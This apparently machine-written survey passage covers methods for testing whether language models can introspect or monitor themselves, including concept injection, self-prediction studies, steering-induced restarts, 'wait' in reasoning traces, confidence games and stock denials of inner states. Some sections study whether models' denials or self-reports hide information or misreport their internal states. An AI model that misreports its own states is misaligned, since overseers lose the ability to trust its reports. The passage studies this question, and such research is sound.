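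The models' denials did hide some information. When models had to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead them to misuse a tool, their choices correlated at +0.21 with their behaviour. But their answers to the question about AI agents in general correlated with it at +0.26, so most of what the denials hid seems to have been general knowledge. These tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting that is consistent across every format, and the researchers did not run the list experiment on the larger models.

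### Labels that the input gives away

This objection can also apply to reports about internal activity, because an outsider who cannot see the activity may still be able to work it out from the input. Singh and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had recorded a model's internal activity as it read short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An and colleagues reduced each recording to a single number and used it to sort the sentences into a high group and a low group. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

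In one version, the number came from a classifier trained to separate ethical from unethical conduct, so a model could get the labels right by judging the conduct described in the sentence. Singh and colleagues then shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. Its number still measured the model's activity but no longer matched any obvious property of the sentence. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

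In the other version, the number came from the direction in which the recordings varied most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word in the model before any layer has processed the sentence. This input showed which words were present but included none of the model's later activity, and the classifier still matched or beat the model at every number of examples.

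They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for instance by giving the Eiffel Tower's country a different capital. The model had to grade how strongly its activity favoured the true or the false answer, on a three-level scale. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", graded the true answer's strength correctly 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48% for the model itself. The names alone therefore contain enough information to do the task this well, though the scores aren't a fair comparison of skill because the classifier learned from several hundred examples and the model from 30.

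The two results show that success on these tasks is not evidence of privileged access, because the tasks do not require it. The models may still have used their internal activity, just as a person who could read a clock might still rely on a sense of time.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection avoids this problem, since the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenter adds a concept. Singh and colleagues accept that it tests for privileged access, but they question whether the model detects the intervention itself or only that its state is unusual.

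To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the model's activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought, though they had seldom done so on ordinary control trials. The researchers then added a third option, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance, choosing "injected" too often, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test but failed the new one.

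These models' reports are therefore poor evidence of an intervention specifically, though they may still be evidence that something unusual is happening. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does monitor itself might detect its state without identifying the cause. The instruction to be obsessed is also extreme. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments with larger models, a single out-of-place word in the conversation caused no false alarms. To claim that a model detects injections and not just oddity, an experimenter needs to test it with prompts that are odd to different degrees.

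### The demand for second-order computation

Passing this harder test would still not satisfy Singh and colleagues. They require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as a state that means "my answer was a guess" and is separate from the guess itself.

Their reason is that everything a language model does depends on its internal activity. A model uses that activity when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody calls this introspection. They compare the distinction to the one between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

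They suggest three signs of such a representation. It should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, not just one. Other parts of the model should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. And it should be separable from whatever cue usually triggers it. For example, if injections make the model's internal numbers larger, an experimenter can enlarge the numbers without an injection, or inject a concept without enlarging them, and check whether the report depends on the injection or on the size of the numbers.

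Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. An experimenter who has only transcripts cannot show that it occurs. Privileged access is a lower standard that an ordinary experiment can check.

### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known positive result compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an outside observer that had a good chance of predicting better. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about their own answers, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they were asked to continue a list of animals. Without training on this task, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its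 own behaviour, and trained a second model, the outside observer, on the same examples.

On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. General ability therefore cannot explain why GPT-4o was worse at predicting Llama. A lack of training cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% as it was trained on more examples.

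In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. Without any new training in self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour better.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models could not predict the main character of a story they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's doubts, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, working out the start of its answer internally and then reading off the letter. A whole story would be too long to simulate that way.

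Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise an objection to the choice of observer. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself best only because its general habits of thought are the same. The harder test is whether it beats a near-copy. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

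direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P(answer "1") − log P(answer "2"), when asked which sentence is better

The researchers averaged the second measure over both orders of the sentences, then compared each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences. The match was closer for more similar models, but a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point. The same was true when the models predicted words.

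The grammar experiment weakens Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it, because its models weren't trained to predict themselves. A decisive test would train near-copies to predict each other. The result about changed behaviour is harder to explain by similarity, though the changed model is still more similar to itself than any other model is.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on newer models and found the same improvement. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

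### Reporting trained preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made general knowledge useless by giving models preferences at random. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

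total = Σ wᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the character's weight for it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights. They worked out from new choices which weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so the trained models could not have been answering from common sense. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models reached 0.74 and 0.75 on the other half. Singh and colleagues describe this as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, and note that the extra training also improved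 reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models.

The reports are not boilerplate, since they vary with weights the researchers chose at random. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model later looks up. In that case the report would be accurate without any monitoring of the decision. Researchers can use reports about a temporary injection, but not reports of a lasting preference, to tell monitoring from recall of a stored fact.

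### How strict a definition?

Whether these results count as introspection depends on the definition. Comșa and Shanahan require only an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes, so they accept a model's inference about its temperature from its own text as introspection. They draw on philosophers who think that people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by interpreting behaviour, and on that view introspection does not require privileged access.

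Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. A researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly says that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, they argue, the self-report is worth no more than an outside evaluation.

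They also tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. They asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models that judged the same sentences were as accurate as the model that had written them. Since none did better than chance, this mainly shows that the models could not report their temperature under these conditions, and is weaker evidence that other models can match an accurate self-report.

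The temperature example separates the main definitions, provided we imagine a model that infers the setting correctly from its own text.

| Definition | What a report needs | Does the temperature inference count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | A fact that a stronger model could not derive from the same training data | Not clearly excluded |
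| Song and colleagues | More reliability than a third party could get at the same cost | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | No |

Lindsey objects to the first two definitions for the same reason, that they let in conclusions anyone could draw from the model's output.

Even the strict definitions do not specify what the third party may do. An observer who sees only one conversation cannot know the weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into the model, but one who can ask it for thousands of choices can calculate them, as the researchers did. Likewise, anyone who can run Llama can find the second letter of its answer by asking the original question. Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, but by Song and colleagues' own standard, this easy alternative ought to count against that interpretation.

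The lighter definition is enough to separate a report from boilerplate when sorting transcripts, because a stock phrase has no causal link to the particular state. The stricter definition matters when someone wants to rely on the report instead of an outside check. An experimenter should state which claim the data support, and what the observer could see and do.

### Adding three comparisons to an experiment

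Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether it would abandon its answer to each of 200 questions if a user objected, then checks what it does. Three comparisons show how much of the predictions' accuracy depends on inside information.

1. Ask the same model about a generic subject, such as "a capable AI assistant", and change nothing else. Small changes matter here. When Blandfort and Pawar also moved the description of the situation into the third person, the correlation for the generic question fell from +0.19 to +0.06.
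2. Ask another model to predict the first one, with the same items and any training examples that the first one had. The two should be as similar as possible, and each should predict the other, so that a difference in ability does not look like self-knowledge. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a version of this for reports about internal signals, in which a different model learns to predict the first model's reports.
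3. Give an observer only the text. This can be a person, a model or a simple classifier trained on some of the questions and tested on the rest. It should see everything that the model had read and written before the report, but not the report itself.

The experimenter then compares the predictions question by question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right about itself on 150 of the 200 questions and the text-only observer is right on 140. The model alone is right on 24 questions and the observer alone on 14. The lead is 10 questions, or 5 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

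(10 ± 1.96 × √(24 + 14 − 10²/200)) / 200

or about −1 to +11 points. The model may have a small advantage, but 200 questions are too few to tell. An accuracy of 75% would have looked impressive without the observer.

If an observer does as well as the model, the report did not need inside information, although the model may have used some. If the model does better, the experimenter should first check that the observer could do the task at all, for instance by giving it questions whose answers are in the text.

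In a concept-injection experiment, the model can easily win the third comparison because the text before the report contains no trace of the injection. The experimenter should still run it on replies where the model wrote other words first, since the concept may have influenced those words. The first comparison is more demanding in this kind of experiment, because it becomes Lederman and Mahowald's question about whether a different model has received an injected thought.

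## Testing whether the words go with a change in behaviour

An experimenter can also check a report against what the model does next. Suppose a model stops halfway through a reply and writes "wait, that's not right". If the phrase reflects self-monitoring, it should appear more often when the model has made a mistake, and the model should then do better than if it hadn't stopped. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the first condition tests monitoring and the second tests control. A model can meet one without the other, for example if it recognises its mistakes but can't fix them.

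### Restarts under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while deliberately steering each reply towards an unrelated subject. They took the steering patterns from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler patterns, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They added one such pattern at every token, so the disturbance lasted for the whole reply.

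The researchers adjusted the strength for each pattern until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. As with concept injection, the strength must be neither too low nor too high.

A judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply wherever the model explicitly started again. It then scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the subject the model was steered towards. In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, losing marks for a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

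A restart counts as successful if the last attempt scores higher than the first, so

successful-restart rate = restart rate × share of restarts that improve

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and about 51% of those restarts improved the score, which gives a successful-restart rate of 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all stayed below 1%. Without steering, the five models together produced no restarts in 7,892 trials.

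Restart phrases meet the first condition because they appeared only when something had gone wrong. But Llama did not signal a problem in more than nine out of ten steered replies, even though its first attempts averaged only 26 points, so the absence of a restart phrase is poor evidence that a reply is on track. The judge also did not count silent recoveries, in which a model returned to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these, but dropped it because a human reader disagreed with most of the recoveries it reported.

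The second condition is harder to establish. If a restart only produced another attempt at random from the same mix of good and bad ones, the new attempt would still be better than the old one about half the time, ignoring ties. It would be better even more often if restarts tend to follow the worst first attempts. An improvement rate of 51% is therefore weak evidence that the model repaired anything.

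### Asking for more restarts

McKenzie and colleagues next added an instruction to the question, telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.3-70B under steering.

| Prompt | Replies with a restart | Replies with a successful restart | Share of restarts that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
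| Question and instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The last column shows that each restart was no more likely to help with the instruction than without it. In 1,000 replies, the instruction adds 243 restarts, of which 110 improve the score and 133 do not. Someone who counted only the phrases would miss this and conclude that the instruction had made the model more than four times better at monitoring itself.

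The instruction is still useful because it produces about four times as many successful restarts. But McKenzie and colleagues don't conclude that it activates an existing monitor, because it may only make the model more likely to write restart phrases. Giving the same instruction without steering could separate these explanations. If the model then interrupted good answers, that would suggest it was writing restart phrases on request rather than monitoring its replies.

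Training had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write replies that wandered off topic, admitted it and then answered the question. One began an explanation of adding fractions with a passage about Roman aqueducts. They trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these examples and ordinary answers. They used only the part of each self-correction example from the admission onwards, so that the model would not learn to wander. As the share of self-correction examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the score stayed flat.

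The model learned the wording of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself. The researchers tested only one training method on one small model, and they never steered the model during training. Training it to recover while being steered might have worked better.

### Reading the text or sensing the disturbance

A model can detect that it has gone off topic from the text it has just written. To test whether this is enough to cause a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies that Llama had written under steering. They placed each passage at the start of a new reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue without steering.

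The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these trials, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of its restarts improved the score. Under steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. (This is below the earlier 7.4% because the experiment needed questions whose replies had stayed off topic long enough to supply a passage.)

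Visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model need not sense the steering. Tracking the quality of its own text still counts as monitoring its performance, but it does not show privileged access, because any reader could see that the passage was off topic.

Visible text may not explain as easily how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. A model continues the text in front of it, so a few sensible sentences could keep the rest of its reply on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation on 447 episodes of self-correction, scoring what the steered model wrote under three conditions.

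| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage, written without steering and matched for length | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic start and correction | 54.5 |

The ready-made passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. On-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the specific wording of a correction may help more than other text, or that the act of correcting engages other internal processes.

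Selection may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers define the phenomenon as a restart that improves the reply, so the 447 episodes were presumably successes, but the continuations of the ready-made passages were not selected for quality. A fairer comparison would include failed restarts.

The researchers also looked for internal patterns that contribute to restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed depending on whether a reply was paired with the right question or the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced Llama's restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and its successful-restart rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random patterns with similar activity had no such effect. The 26 patterns thus seem to play some part in restarts, but they could be responding to the off-topic text, so this result doesn't show that the model detects the steering itself.

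### "Wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, produce these phrases without any steering. A version of OLMo 3, for example, used "wait" 36 times in a single solution. Developers and researchers often take the word as a sign of doubt or sudden insight.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether "wait" follows mistakes. For each maths problem, they prepared a passage of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both, and they checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. They ran the test on OLMo 3 7B before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded correct final answers.

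| Version of OLMo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The word carries information in this model, and it became a better signal with training. The model also became more likely to use it in ordinary solutions, where its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens.

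A single "wait" can still be weak evidence of an error if errors are rare. Suppose 50 steps in 1,000 contain an error. At the trained model's rates, "wait" would follow about 37 of those errors and about 241 of the 950 correct steps, so only 13% of its occurrences would follow an error. The same calculation gives 11% for the model before training.

A model can also solve problems well without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never wrote the word. Training raised their accuracy on maths problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote it. Models usually picked up the word from their training data, such as examples of written-out reasoning. An experimenter who compares two models by counting "wait" may therefore be comparing their training data.

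### Whether reflection changes the answer

The injected errors test the first condition, whether the phrase follows a mistake. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at what reflection achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection, whether or not it contained a word like "wait".

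More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% makes reflection look worse than it is, because many first answers were already right and only needed confirming. A fairer figure is the share of wrong answers that were immediately followed by a right one. Kang and colleagues report shares of 3.6% to 5.9% for two smaller models that they had trained on examples of reasoning. Some of these problems may have been too hard for the models, so a low share doesn't prove that they failed to detect their mistakes.

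The same experiment varied the share of training examples that contained a real correction, from none to all. The share made no consistent difference to how often the models fixed a wrong answer. In McKenzie and colleagues' training experiment, too, examples of self-correction did not make a model better at correcting itself.

Kang and colleagues' figures leave out any rethinking before the first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides occurrences of "wait" at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. The word tends to introduce an alternative before the jump ("Wait, but in this case") and a double check after it. An experimenter should code the two uses separately, since only the earlier one has much chance of changing the answer.

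Another approach is to compare the accuracy of solutions with and without a change of strategy, but this comparison can mislead. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, a version of Qwen2.5-7B got 28.2% of maths solutions right when it changed strategy partway and 66.1% when it didn't. Changing strategy may have lowered accuracy, but good self-monitoring would produce the same pattern if it prompted changes mainly when a solution was already going badly.

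Comparing attempts at the same problem removes part of this bias. For a smaller version of Qwen2.5, it reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap could arise because the model changes strategy in attempts that are already failing.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro avoided the problem by intervening. They had the small model answer each maths question, then ran it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crossword clues, the gain was less than half a percentage point. Reconsidering can evidently help with maths, but the researchers chose when the model did it, so the result doesn't show that the model can choose the right moment itself.

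In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the reasoning steps before a correct self-check, then asked the model for the answer. The model sometimes used the check to recover the right answer, but at other times it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. A passage that reads as verification may therefore have almost no effect on the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, provide evidence that the phrases are more than boilerplate. They trained a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity, to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would eventually give. Backtracking and apparent moments of insight occurred almost only in replies where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift came at the same point. The phrases may show that a model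 is unsure about a question without marking the moment it changes its mind.

### Betting on one's own answers

Ackerman avoids having to interpret phrases by giving models decisions to make. The design comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, the model first answers a set of questions in an ordinary test. It then sees how a fictional teammate did on 50 practice questions. It can answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model with access to its own confidence should answer the questions it is likely to get right and delegate the others, without ever having to say that it feels sure.

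The difficulty is that questions give away how hard they are. A model could delegate every long question full of symbols because such questions are usually hard, and an outside observer could do the same. Ackerman therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after removing what a third thing explains. For a single control it is

r(xy, controlling for z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

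Here x is whether the model got the question right in the ordinary test, y is whether it chose to answer in the game, and z is how easy the question looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x and y have a correlation of 0.30, and that each has a correlation of 0.50 with z. The partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07. In this example, how easy the question looks accounts for nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge.

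Ackerman's controls included the subject, the length of the question, the share of characters that were not letters and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many models still showed a positive partial correlation, but the highest across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. Few models showed an effect on all four sets, and newer models generally did better.

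Whether an answer was right is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. With four options, entropy is 2 when the model gives each a probability of 25%, and about 0.24 when it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. Most of these models tended to answer when their entropy had been low and delegate when it had been high. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best of them.

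Models also relied heavily on surface features of the question, often at least as much as on their own uncertainty. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, even though they were better than average at those questions. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with a teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone. It did so on two of the question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

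The game also shows that a model's statements can differ widely from its decisions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices unprompted, but it put its practice score at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, and some of its choices contradicted the reasons it had just given. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their ratings generally tracked superficial features of the question more closely than their choices in the game did, and tracked their earlier uncertainty less closely. These models' choices were usually better evidence of self-monitoring than their statements.

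### Avoiding a forgotten answer

While the Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell that it knows an answer, Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test with its previous answer removed, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

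Models also change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said only that the previous response had been lost. The score compares the two rates:

score = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 10% of its answers in the control and 55% in the game, it scores (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.5. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. The best models in the study made about half the change they should have.

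Surface difficulty is less of a problem here, because knowing that a question is hard doesn't reveal which option the model picked. But a model could change its answers without any self-knowledge by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that reveal their probabilities:

- **Random choice** would give chance accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong. Nearly all the models did better than chance.
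- **Choosing an implausible option** would not favour the model's second choice from the earlier test. Most models did favour it.
- **Becoming more erratic** would raise entropy. It rose in several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more than in the control and passed all three checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Some models that did well at delegating failed here, so the two games seem to measure different abilities.

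Neither game settles the question of privileged access. An outside observer that usually gave the same answers as the model could also do well in the Second Chance Game by avoiding its own first choice. The near-copies from the grammar experiment by Song, Mahowald and Hu would make good observers.

### Confidence on right and wrong answers

When a model attaches a confidence level to each answer, the experimenter can use signal detection theory to score it. Psychologists call judgements about the world type 1 and judgements about one's own answers type 2. A type-2 hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a type-2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. With H₂ and F₂ as the rates of each,

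type-2 d' = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 questions right. It is confident about 96 of the 120 right answers and 40 of the 80 wrong ones, so H₂ is 80%, F₂ is 50% and type-2 d' is 0.84. A model that was confident about every answer would score 0, however accurate it was.

An experimenter can test stock hedges directly by coding each answer for a phrase such as "I may be wrong", then checking whether the phrase appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Cacioli used a type-2 measure of this kind to compare how often models withdrew wrong and right answers.

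When confidence is graded, the experimenter can use the type-2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than injected trials from sham ones. Ackerman calculated it from the probabilities that models gave to their answers in the ordinary test, and found values between 0.5 and 0.75. So even a model with full access to those probabilities would have had an imperfect guide to which questions to delegate.

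Type-2 scores have the same weakness as the Delegate Game if the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that look easy and 100 that look hard. It gets 90 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones right, and it is confident about all of the easy ones and none of the hard ones.

| Questions | Right answers: confident / total | Wrong answers: confident / total |
|---|---|---|
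| Look easy | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 |
| Look hard | 0 / 40 | 0 / 60 |
| All | 90 / 130 (69%) | 10 / 70 (14%) |

Within each group, the model is exactly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its confidence does not indicate which of its answers are mistakes. Type-2 d' over all the questions is still high, at about 1.57. The experimenter should calculate the score separately for questions of similar apparent difficulty, or have another model rate its confidence in the first model's answers and compare the two scores.

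Accuracy also affects type-2 d'. A more accurate model will usually separate its right and wrong answers more clearly than a less accurate one, even if both make equally good use of the evidence they have. Psychologists therefore often report meta-d', which is the type-1 d' that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person used all the evidence behind the answer. Dividing meta-d' by the actual type-1 d' gives a ratio of 1 for someone who uses all the evidence and less than 1 for someone who loses some of it. To compare two models whose accuracy differs, an experimenter should use this ratio or choose questions on which both models are equally accurate.

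## When a standard denial hides a signal

A stock denial can mislead an experimenter as easily as a stock claim of self-observation. When a model writes "As an AI, I don't have internal states to notice", it may be repeating a phrase from its training regardless of what is happening inside it. Researchers have tested whether a denial hides anything by changing the conditions that produce it and by examining the model's internal activity while it answers no.

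### Disclaimers that depend on the format

Maczan studied eight pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The base models received the prompts as plain text, and the post-trained models received them both as plain text and in the chat template. Running each of the 40 prompts ten times per model and format produced 9,600 replies. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what happens computationally as it writes. The table shows how often replies to those ten contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or an experiential claim, such as "I feel".

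| Model and format | Disclaimer | Experiential claim |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The template had the same two effects in all eight models. With the template, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings when asked what it feels like to be itself, but without the template it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

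Answers in plain text may be no more accurate than answers given with the template. Post-trained models without the template made experiential claims nearly three times as often as base models, so removing it does not simply restore what the model would have written before post-training. Plain text may also look like the beginning of a story or essay, in which "I feel" is a natural continuation. Maczan varied only the format, not any internal state, so the study can't show that the answers in either format are accurate. It does show that a model's rate of denial depends partly on the format, an effect that an experimenter who always uses the template will miss.

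### Steering the disclaimer

Maczan then looked for a pattern behind the disclaimers in three of the post-trained models. The method was to average the activity at a middle layer when the model was disclaiming and subtract the average when it was not. Maczan added the resulting vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, at every token of the reply. These are the disclaimer rates with the chat template:

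| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 75% | 90% |

Adding the vector without the template raised the disclaimer rate to 50%, 53% and 75% in the three models, at least as high as with the template. The template therefore acts somewhat like a fixed push towards disclaiming.

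As a control, Maczan steered with a random vector of the same length. It made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the disclaimer vector had lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that drop is no evidence that the vector is specific to disclaimers. The rise to 70% is better evidence, because the random vector lowered the rate. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for why the control failed in Qwen. Testing many random vectors would show how often one of that length changes the rate this much.

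Subtracting the disclaimer vector mostly didn't produce more claims of experience, which it should have done if disclaimers and such claims were opposite ends of one scale. The vectors for the two had a cosine of 0.17 to 0.44, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. At least in these models, disclaimers don't seem to suppress claims of experience that would otherwise appear.

### Denials in 115 models

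Across a wider range of models, standard denials are less common than Maczan's figures might suggest. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) analysed 4,595 three-turn conversations with 115 models, about 40 for each. The model first chose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, then wrote the piece, and in the third turn described the quality of its thinking and rated it on 16 scales, such as "simulated" to "authentic". A judge then labelled the first and third turns for denials and hedges.

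A turn with a denial scores 1 point, and a turn with a hedge but no denial scores 0.5. The denial rate for a model is

denial rate = average points per conversation / 2

In the first turn, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and hedged in 1.4%. In the final survey, they denied having experience in 18.0% and hedged in 6.2%. Most of the denials came from a minority of models, since 84 of the 115 models gave denials in no more than a quarter of their conversations at either turn. The Qwen 3.5 models gave denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both turns. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% in the first turn to 85% in the survey, so even one model's rate can depend heavily on the question.

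The points system treats a hedge as half a denial, so the final score can't separate the two. A model gets 50% if it hedges in both turns, or if it flatly denies having preferences and then answers the survey without reservation. DeTure also lists as a limitation that "the question is genuinely uncertain" receives the same label as "As an AI, I have no preferences", which contradicts the scoring rule's different values for hedges and denials. If the judge did count some hedges as denials, the rates of flat denial are too high. Coding the two separately matters in experiments on self-monitoring because "I can't be sure" may be an accurate report.

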